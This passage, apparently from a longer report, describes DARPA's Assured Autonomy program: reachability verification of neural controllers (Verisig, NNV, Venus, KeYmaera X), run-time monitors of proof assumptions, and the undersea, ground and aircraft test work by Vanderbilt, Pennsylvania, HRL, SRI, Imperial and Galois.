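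The full simulation was too complicated to verify, so the researchers replaced everything except the controller. They used one neural network in place of the forward-looking sonar and another in place of the formula that turns the controller's outputs into commands. They replaced the vehicle and its low-level controls with a linear model that had eight state variables and was fitted to data from the simulator.

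They then used reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of possible states instead of a single simulated run. For each one-second step, the software calculates every output the networks could give for the current set, then a region containing every position the vehicle could reach next. The region is somewhat too large because the software simplifies its shape to keep the calculation manageable. If the region never touches the forbidden zone, the model is safe. An overlap doesn't prove that the vehicle could hit the zone, because the simplification alone might have caused it.

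The researchers tried four scenarios. In three, the vehicle provably cleared the obstacle, after 24, 29 and 30 seconds. In one of those three, it turned early and stayed at least 12 metres away, which is safe but possibly wasteful on an inspection. In the fourth, the vehicle started within 17 metres of the obstacle and headed towards it. The result was inconclusive because the region touched the forbidden zone at 11 seconds.

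Each proof covered little more than a single starting point, because each state variable could vary by only 0.0001 either way. In a validation run, the linear model's position differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 metres on average. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues considered this small for a two-metre vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second, but it is almost a third of the safety distance. The proofs are good evidence that the method can handle several connected networks, but weaker evidence that the vehicle is safe.

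Repeating the analysis during the mission avoids some of these problems, because each calculation starts from the vehicle's latest estimated state. Johnson showed simulated missions in which a monitor predicts where the vehicle could go with healthy thrusters and with a failed one. This version assumes that the neural network's command stays the same for a short period, and does not analyse the network itself. If a collision is possible, a backup controller can take over. The prediction still depends on an accurate model of the vehicle.

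### Pennsylvania's Verisig

Insup Lee led the University of Pennsylvania's project. The university also lists five other faculty members, Rajeev Alur, Manfred Morari, George Pappas, Oleg Sokolsky and James Weimer, and a University of Virginia group under Nicola Bezzo. It is unclear which parts of the work the Virginia group did.

Pennsylvania's best-known tool for the program, Verisig, also uses reachability analysis, but it rewrites the neural network, a long formula made of layers, as differential equations (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018). Differential equations also describe how a vehicle moves, so existing software can analyse the network and the vehicle's motion together.

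The method applies to networks whose neurons use a smooth S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. Ivanov and colleagues introduced an artificial time t and defined g(t) = σ(tx). At t = 0, g is always 0.5. At t = 1, it equals the neuron's output. In between, it changes at the rate

dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g).

If x is 2, g starts at 0.5 and rises to about 0.88, the neuron's original output. The network's output is now the end point of a differential equation, though the network itself is unchanged.

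Verisig runs the layers in order by using a hybrid system, a model that switches between modes, each with its own equations. For example, the temperature of a room with a thermostat follows one equation when the heater is on and another when it is off. In Verisig, each hidden layer is a mode. When t reaches 1, the system passes the results to the next layer and resets t. The final output becomes the command to the vehicle model, which moves until the next command is due. A tool called Flow* then calculates a region that contains every state the system can reach.

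Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They divided the possible starting positions into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car would reach the top with the required score. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. The proof failed for the thirteenth interval, and they found a starting position from which the car scored 88 instead of the required 90, so the failure reflected a real fault.

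The group later replaced the differential equations for the neurons with polynomials with guaranteed error limits. These limits can widen quickly from layer to layer. *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, added two techniques that slow this growth, and let the tool analyse the neurons in a layer in parallel. For a small racing car, the new version took about an hour, compared with over 14 hours for the earlier tool. The group tried both Verisig 2.0 and NNV, the verifier from Johnson's group, on 13 controllers. Verisig 2.0 verified 12 of them and NNV verified none. However, all 13 used neurons with smooth functions, and NNV's developers had concentrated on neurons with simpler, piecewise-linear functions, like those in Vanderbilt's undersea controller. None of the ten benchmark problems involved an undersea vehicle.

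### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A proof of this kind holds only if the vehicle starts in a suitable state and behaves as the model predicts. Pennsylvania's researchers therefore estimated during operation whether these assumptions still held. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on the pipeline problem, using a simulator that Northrop Grumman had helped develop.

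The vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, the range of its side-looking sonar, for the next 30 seconds. In each run it started 12 to 22 metres away and heading towards the pipe, so it needed to make a sharp left turn. There was also a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit the turn. Two monitors watched the vehicle:

- The state monitor estimated the probability that the vehicle's position and heading were among those for which the proof had succeeded.
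- The model monitor checked whether the last four observations were consistent with the mathematical model. A stuck fin would make them inconsistent.

The proof requires both assumptions to hold, so the simplest way to combine the monitors is to multiply their probabilities. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried methods that learn from data on how the two monitors behave together.

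They collected 194 runs and made one prediction for each of the first 20 seconds of each run, 3,880 in total. The first measure in the table is the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen safe moment than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would get 0.5. The second is the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the vehicle stayed safe.

| Monitor | Telling safe from unsafe | Average gap |
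|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.80 | 11 percentage points |
| Model monitor alone | 0.66 | 24 points |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 11 points |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.83 | 8 points |
| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 14 points |

Multiplying the probabilities was only slightly better than using the state monitor alone. The Bayesian combination was much better at separating safe from unsafe moments, but it needs data from both monitors together, so developing them separately becomes somewhat less convenient. The assumptions were well chosen, because the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time when they failed. A warning that they had failed was therefore rarely a false alarm about safety.

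Overconfidence is the more dangerous error. The product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points in its worst confidence band. Ruchkin and colleagues could remove this overconfidence by penalising it during calibration, but the average gap then grew from 11 points to 31. A vehicle using the cautious setting would probably abandon many inspections it could have finished safely. Multiplication also assumes that the two failures are roughly independent. This is questionable because a stuck fin can also carry the vehicle into a position the proof doesn't cover, although the researchers found that the assumption approximately held in their experiments.

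### A design suite and a set of methods

Both teams worked on verification, monitoring and assurance cases, but they had different assignments. Vanderbilt was to deliver an integrated design suite. Its modelling environment gives engineers a record that connects the design, training data, tests and safety argument. The safety argument is the weak point, because engineers still have to decide how much each piece of evidence should count.

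Pennsylvania's project was a set of methods connected by the idea of proving safety under stated assumptions and then monitoring those assumptions. Other parts of the project covered changes in incoming data, specifying goals for learned controllers, and planning in places without a map. Pennsylvania's approach gives a more explicit way than Vanderbilt's to get from the proof to a number for how safe the vehicle currently is. Its methods are also easier to adopt separately, but the user has to connect them. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal reflects this difference. It lists Vanderbilt's ALC Design Studio as an integrated tool and has an entry under formal verification whose description matches Verisig.

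### DARPA's claims and the missing sea trials

At the end of the first phase, DARPA reported that learned components had significantly reduced the time and energy the vehicle needed for its test mission. The vehicle needed only basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, and could do in one mission what would typically take several. This is plausible, because a conventional inspection might need one mission to locate a pipe and another to look more closely, with time in between for people to study the data. But DARPA gave no figures for the time or energy saved and did not describe the baseline. The savings would come mainly from the learned components, and they are not evidence that the assurance tools made the vehicle safer.

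DARPA said the teams had integrated their technology into an undersea "demonstration platform", which could mean a vehicle, a simulator or both. The Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania experiments described here all took place in simulation. There may also have been some trials in water, since Alif mentions that pipe-following algorithms also worked in "real-life experiments", though without giving a place, date or results.

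For the second phase, DARPA planned to cover more hazards, make the tools cope better with changes in the environment and improve the vehicle's responses when something went wrong. No public account seems to exist of a sea trial that tested any of this, and the undersea monitoring that Johnson presented in February 2024 was still simulated. DARPA's *Manta Ray UUV Prototype Completes In-Water Testing* (2024) reports that Northrop Grumman tested a large undersea vehicle off southern California in February and March 2024, but that vehicle belonged to a separate DARPA program, and the tests covered its propulsion, steering and movement through the water.

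## The Army's ground vehicle with HRL, and the SRI and Imperial College awards

The program's ground vehicle seems to have been a late addition. In a 2017 briefing, Neema expected two platforms. After interviewing Neema on 21 May 2018, Inside Defense named only the Boeing and Northrop Grumman testbeds. By January 2020, DARPA was describing a third platform team, the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, which worked with an autonomous Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle.

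The Army probably joined between those two dates, and by late 2019, because the 18-month first phase had ended by then. No public document seems to give the date or the terms. If the money came through a transfer between agencies, there would be no award notice.

### HRL's ExACT toolkit

HRL Laboratories, which Boeing and General Motors jointly owned, was the only assurance team that DARPA reported for this vehicle. Its $10 million contract paid for the Expressive Assurance Case Toolkit (ExACT), a project that Michael Warren and Aleksey Nogin managed. In HRL's *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018), Warren said the company did not yet know which platforms DARPA would select for testing, and that ExACT could be applied to any autonomous platform.

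Warren described two stages of work. In the first, engineers write down the driving algorithm, a physical model of the vehicle and the safety requirements, such as not skidding off the road. They then prove that a vehicle that follows the algorithm and behaves like the model can't break the requirements. The proof depends on assumptions about things like friction and tyre condition. In the second stage, a run-time monitor checks whether those assumptions still hold.

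For example, suppose a proof assumes that the vehicle can slow down by 6 metres per second every second. From a speed of 10 metres per second, it would stop in about 8 metres. If wet grass cuts the braking rate in half, the vehicle needs almost 17 metres. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the vehicle, and the monitor has to detect this in time.

HRL almost certainly paid Carnegie Mellon University for some of the research. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), written entirely by Carnegie Mellon researchers, credits DARPA under HRL's contract number. A subcontract is the obvious explanation, although neither organisation appears to have announced one. HigherGov lists a subcontracting plan for the contract but names no subcontractors, and no others are known.

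### How the proof and monitor work

Carnegie Mellon's research shows how to combine a proof with a monitor. Bohrer and colleagues start with a robot that drives in a straight line towards a point it must not pass. The distance left is d, the top speed is V, and T is the longest time between two decisions. If d is at least T × V, the robot may choose any speed up to V. Otherwise it must stop. With a top speed of 5 metres per second and a decision at least every 0.2 seconds, the robot can't travel more than a metre between decisions, so it may keep moving only if it has at least a metre left.

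The statement to prove is

(d ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 and T ≥ 0) → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0.

The star means that the robot may decide and move any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the result must hold after every possible run. No permitted speed can take d below zero in one round, so d can't fall below zero after any number of rounds. The researchers write such proofs in KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *KeYmaera X* page, the program's soundness depends on a core of only 2,000 lines of code, which makes the checker easier to trust.

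A real robot also has to turn, speed up and brake. In the full model, a planner gives the robot a series of waypoints, each with a position, a curve to follow and a range of speeds. The robot only has to stay within a band around the curve, because no real vehicle follows a curve perfectly. Bohrer and colleagues proved that the robot would stay within the band and that it could always drive the rest of the way to the waypoint. They needed the second proof because a robot that never moves is safe but doesn't reach its waypoint.

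The driving software can be anything, including a neural network. At each decision, the monitor checks whether the proof covers the proposed command, and applies the brakes if it doesn't. It also checks whether the robot's movement matches the model. Engineers can therefore change the driving software without repeating the proof. Another tool, VeriPhy, turns the monitor into machine code and proves that the translation preserved the guarantee.

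Bohrer and colleagues tested this in AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles. The simulated vehicle generally met the model's assumptions, but more aggressive driving software violated them more often. The proof also depends on perfect sensors and on the planner choosing safe waypoints. If the planner puts a waypoint on the far side of a boulder, the robot can hit the boulder without breaking any of the rules.

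### The test on the MRZR

HRL's test on the MRZR partly addressed the missing piece, obstacle detection. According to DARPA, HRL first used its tools to calculate situations in which a learned component might behave unexpectedly, then confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behaviour. It then worked with the Army to install its toolkit and learned components on the vehicle, which had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles.

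The MRZR used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. HRL's learned method labelled each point as ground or not ground, and the vehicle treated the non-ground points as possible obstacles. The vehicle may hit a rock if the method labels it as ground, and may stop or detour unnecessarily if the method labels a gentle slope as not ground.

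DARPA wrote that HRL had verified the method against "mathematical correctness properties" and that the method performed significantly better than a baseline system. DARPA did not list the properties, identify the baseline or give error rates. The properties must have been narrower than "every point labelled as ground is ground", because nobody has a mathematical definition of ground that covers ditches, tall grass and loose rock.

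DARPA describes HRL's toolkit in general terms as including computer-checked proofs and a monitor that measures departures from a mathematical model, which closely matches the Carnegie Mellon approach. The MRZR therefore probably used some version of KeYmaera X and its monitors, but this has not been publicly confirmed. HRL's contract ran until 2024, but there is no public account of later tests on the vehicle.

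### SRI's ALES project

DARPA's 2020 account left out at least two research groups. One was at SRI International, where Susmit Jha led a team with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) as subcontractors, according to SRI's article about a later project. In its list of research grants and contracts, SRI calls the work "ALES in Assured Autonomy" and puts its own funding at $2.02 million. That figure may or may not include the money SRI passed on to the two universities, but either way the award was probably well below the $7 million at which the Pentagon announces contracts.

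What ALES built is harder to establish. The 2021 paper that cites SRI's probable contract number is about detecting inputs unlike the training data, so ALES very likely included that work. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal also lists a tool that uses "predictive coding" to measure a model's uncertainty. The list doesn't name the tool's maker, but the idea resembles one that Jha's group used later. In that approach, a system predicts its sensor readings and compares them with the actual readings. If a car's software predicts an empty road and the camera shows something else, either the camera is wrong or the world has changed, and the software should be less confident in both cases.

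*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2022) divides an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses the model to choose safe behaviour. The three presented the work at a safety conference in 2020, during the program, but it is unclear whether ALES paid for it.

No public source seems to connect ALES with a vehicle. SRI may have worked with one of the three platform teams after January 2020, or may have supplied methods to other assurance teams. The paper with two contract numbers suggests a link with the University of Pennsylvania, which worked on the undersea vehicle, but shared authorship does not show that SRI tested software on that vehicle.

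### Imperial College's contract

The other missing group was at Imperial College London, under Alessio Lomuscio. The college's *SAIL (formerly VAS) group is awarded a grant for the DARPA Assured Autonomy project* reported the award in March 2018. The group's papers with Boeing cite a contract number, FA8750-18-C-0095, so the group probably used "grant" loosely.

Imperial was probably a prime contractor. The award number falls among those of the other 2018 awards and doesn't match any known holder's, and the group announced the award as its own. The main reason for doubt is that Boeing staff co-wrote the papers, but the number is unlikely to be Boeing's. If it were, Boeing would have been paying for a verification tool while also serving as an evaluator, and DARPA had barred platform teams from assurance work. An award notice would settle the question, but none seems to exist.

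Imperial College London's *Assured Autonomy (2018 - 2022)* lists Venus as the project's software. Venus determines whether a neural network's output stays within an allowed range for every input in a given range. It works on networks whose neurons use the function max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. Each neuron is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z.

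Venus describes the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities, with an on-off variable for each neuron's state. It adds the opposite of the requirement and uses an optimisation program to look for a solution. Any solution is an input that breaks the requirement, and if there is none, Venus has proved that the network meets the requirement. Given enough time, the method always gives one of these two results, but the number of on-off combinations doubles with each added neuron. Venus shortens the search partly by finding neurons whose states depend on each other.

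### What Imperial verified for Boeing

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied Venus to two networks that Boeing built for the program. The first had to recognise objects in an aircraft's path. Boeing trained it on people and ground vehicles, and wanted it to report anything else, such as another aircraft, as a novel object. The network gave one score for "vehicle" and one for "person", and reported a novel object if neither score reached its threshold.

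The researchers chose 20 images that the network classified correctly. They asked whether changing every pixel value by up to a given amount could alter the answer, and gave Venus two hours per image:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Proved robust | Found a failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. The changes in the first two rows are smaller than that, so the 26 successful proofs offer little practical reassurance. The failures are more useful; in one, a change of at most 0.01 made the network label a ground vehicle as a novel object. Even without such changes, the network had an overall error rate of about 30%, which robustness proofs don't address.

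The second network determines whether an aircraft should abandon its landing because another vehicle might be in the way. Its eight inputs describe the position, heading and speed of both. Boeing's system rejects the landing if the predicted chance of a collision exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 75% for their analysis. They tested 50 safe situations and 50 that led to a collision. The network classified all the safe ones as safe under every disturbance they tried. For the collisions, its classification held in 48 cases under small disturbances and in 45 under the largest. Failures here are dangerous because the network would let the aircraft continue landing. However, Kouvaros and colleagues suggested that a large disturbance might make landing actually safe in some of the situations.

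Venus took less than a second on each of these questions. The network had 256 neurons in its hidden layers, compared with about 100,000 in the image network.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues moved on to a Boeing network with about two million adjustable parameters. The network finds 16 known points on a runway, such as the corners and painted markings, in a camera image of 112 by 112 pixels. A conventional geometric method then uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation during landing. The researchers had to rebuild much of Venus to handle the network.

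They again used 20 images and required all 16 points to stay on the same pixels. When the whole image's brightness changed by up to 0.05, the network passed on 16 images and failed on four. When each pixel changed independently by up to 0.001, it failed on eight, and Venus ran out of time on the other 12. Independent changes are much harder to withstand because each of the image's 12,544 pixels can change in whatever way is worst for the network, which rarely happens with real camera noise.

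The requirement was also strict, because the network failed if a point moved by one pixel, even though the aircraft's calculated position might barely change. Kouvaros and colleagues concluded that the network was likely to introduce errors in use, but they did not measure the size of the resulting position errors, which engineers would most want to know for a landing system.

These papers connect Imperial with Boeing's aircraft work, although DARPA had not named Imperial as one of Boeing's partners. They don't report any tests of Venus on board an aircraft.

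### Galois and the tools portal

The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes about 25 tools, but its list mostly omits who made them. The KeYmaera X page, however, credits Carnegie Mellon, and the portal's *Venus* page credits Imperial. Both pages acknowledge partial support from the program, which agrees with the contract numbers in the papers.

The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *CSAF* page names three contributors from another participant, the software research company Galois, and acknowledges partial support from Assured Autonomy. It doesn't give a contract number or an amount, so Galois could have been a prime contractor or a subcontractor.

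CSAF, the Control Systems Analysis Framework, reduces the work of testing a controller, whether engineers wrote it by hand or trained it. Engineers build a simulated vehicle from separate components that exchange messages, so they can replace one controller with another without changing the rest. The example on the page is an F-16 fighter with an autopilot that prevents it from flying into the ground. The F-16 was a demonstration model, so it isn't evidence that the program had a fourth test vehicle.

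An entry on the portal is weak evidence of funding without an acknowledgement like this. For example, the portal lists an implementation of AlphaZero, a method the AI company DeepMind developed for playing board games, but that doesn't make DeepMind a performer.

### The teams that returned in 2023

Several of the same organisations later joined Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a DARPA program to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to reach conclusions. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (September 2023) named four organisations that had worked on Assured Autonomy, SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace, to develop assurance methods. The four were also to develop new algorithms, along with Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Central Florida and Monash University in Australia.

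In ANSR, DARPA split the platform teams' old role between two organisations. The company Systems & Technology Research develops the use cases, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tests the other teams' technology on them. The plan was to begin in gaming environments and finish with a live exercise of an autonomous system carrying out a surveillance and reconnaissance mission.

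DARPA's list doesn't distinguish prime contractors from subcontractors. SRI describes Carnegie Mellon, UCLA and the US Military Academy as partners in its ANSR project, TrinityAI, which Jha also leads. Some of the universities on DARPA's list may therefore not have their own contracts. SRI gives its ANSR funding as $5.4 million, more than two and a half times its figure for ALES.

Vanderbilt's ANSR contract may be FA8750-23-C-0518. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* credits Assured Autonomy and ANSR under two contract numbers, this one and Vanderbilt's Assured Autonomy number. If the match is right, AFRL Rome also awarded Vanderbilt's ANSR contract. The 2023 announcement does not name HRL, Pennsylvania, SGT, Imperial, Boeing, Northrop Grumman or the Army's vehicle centre.
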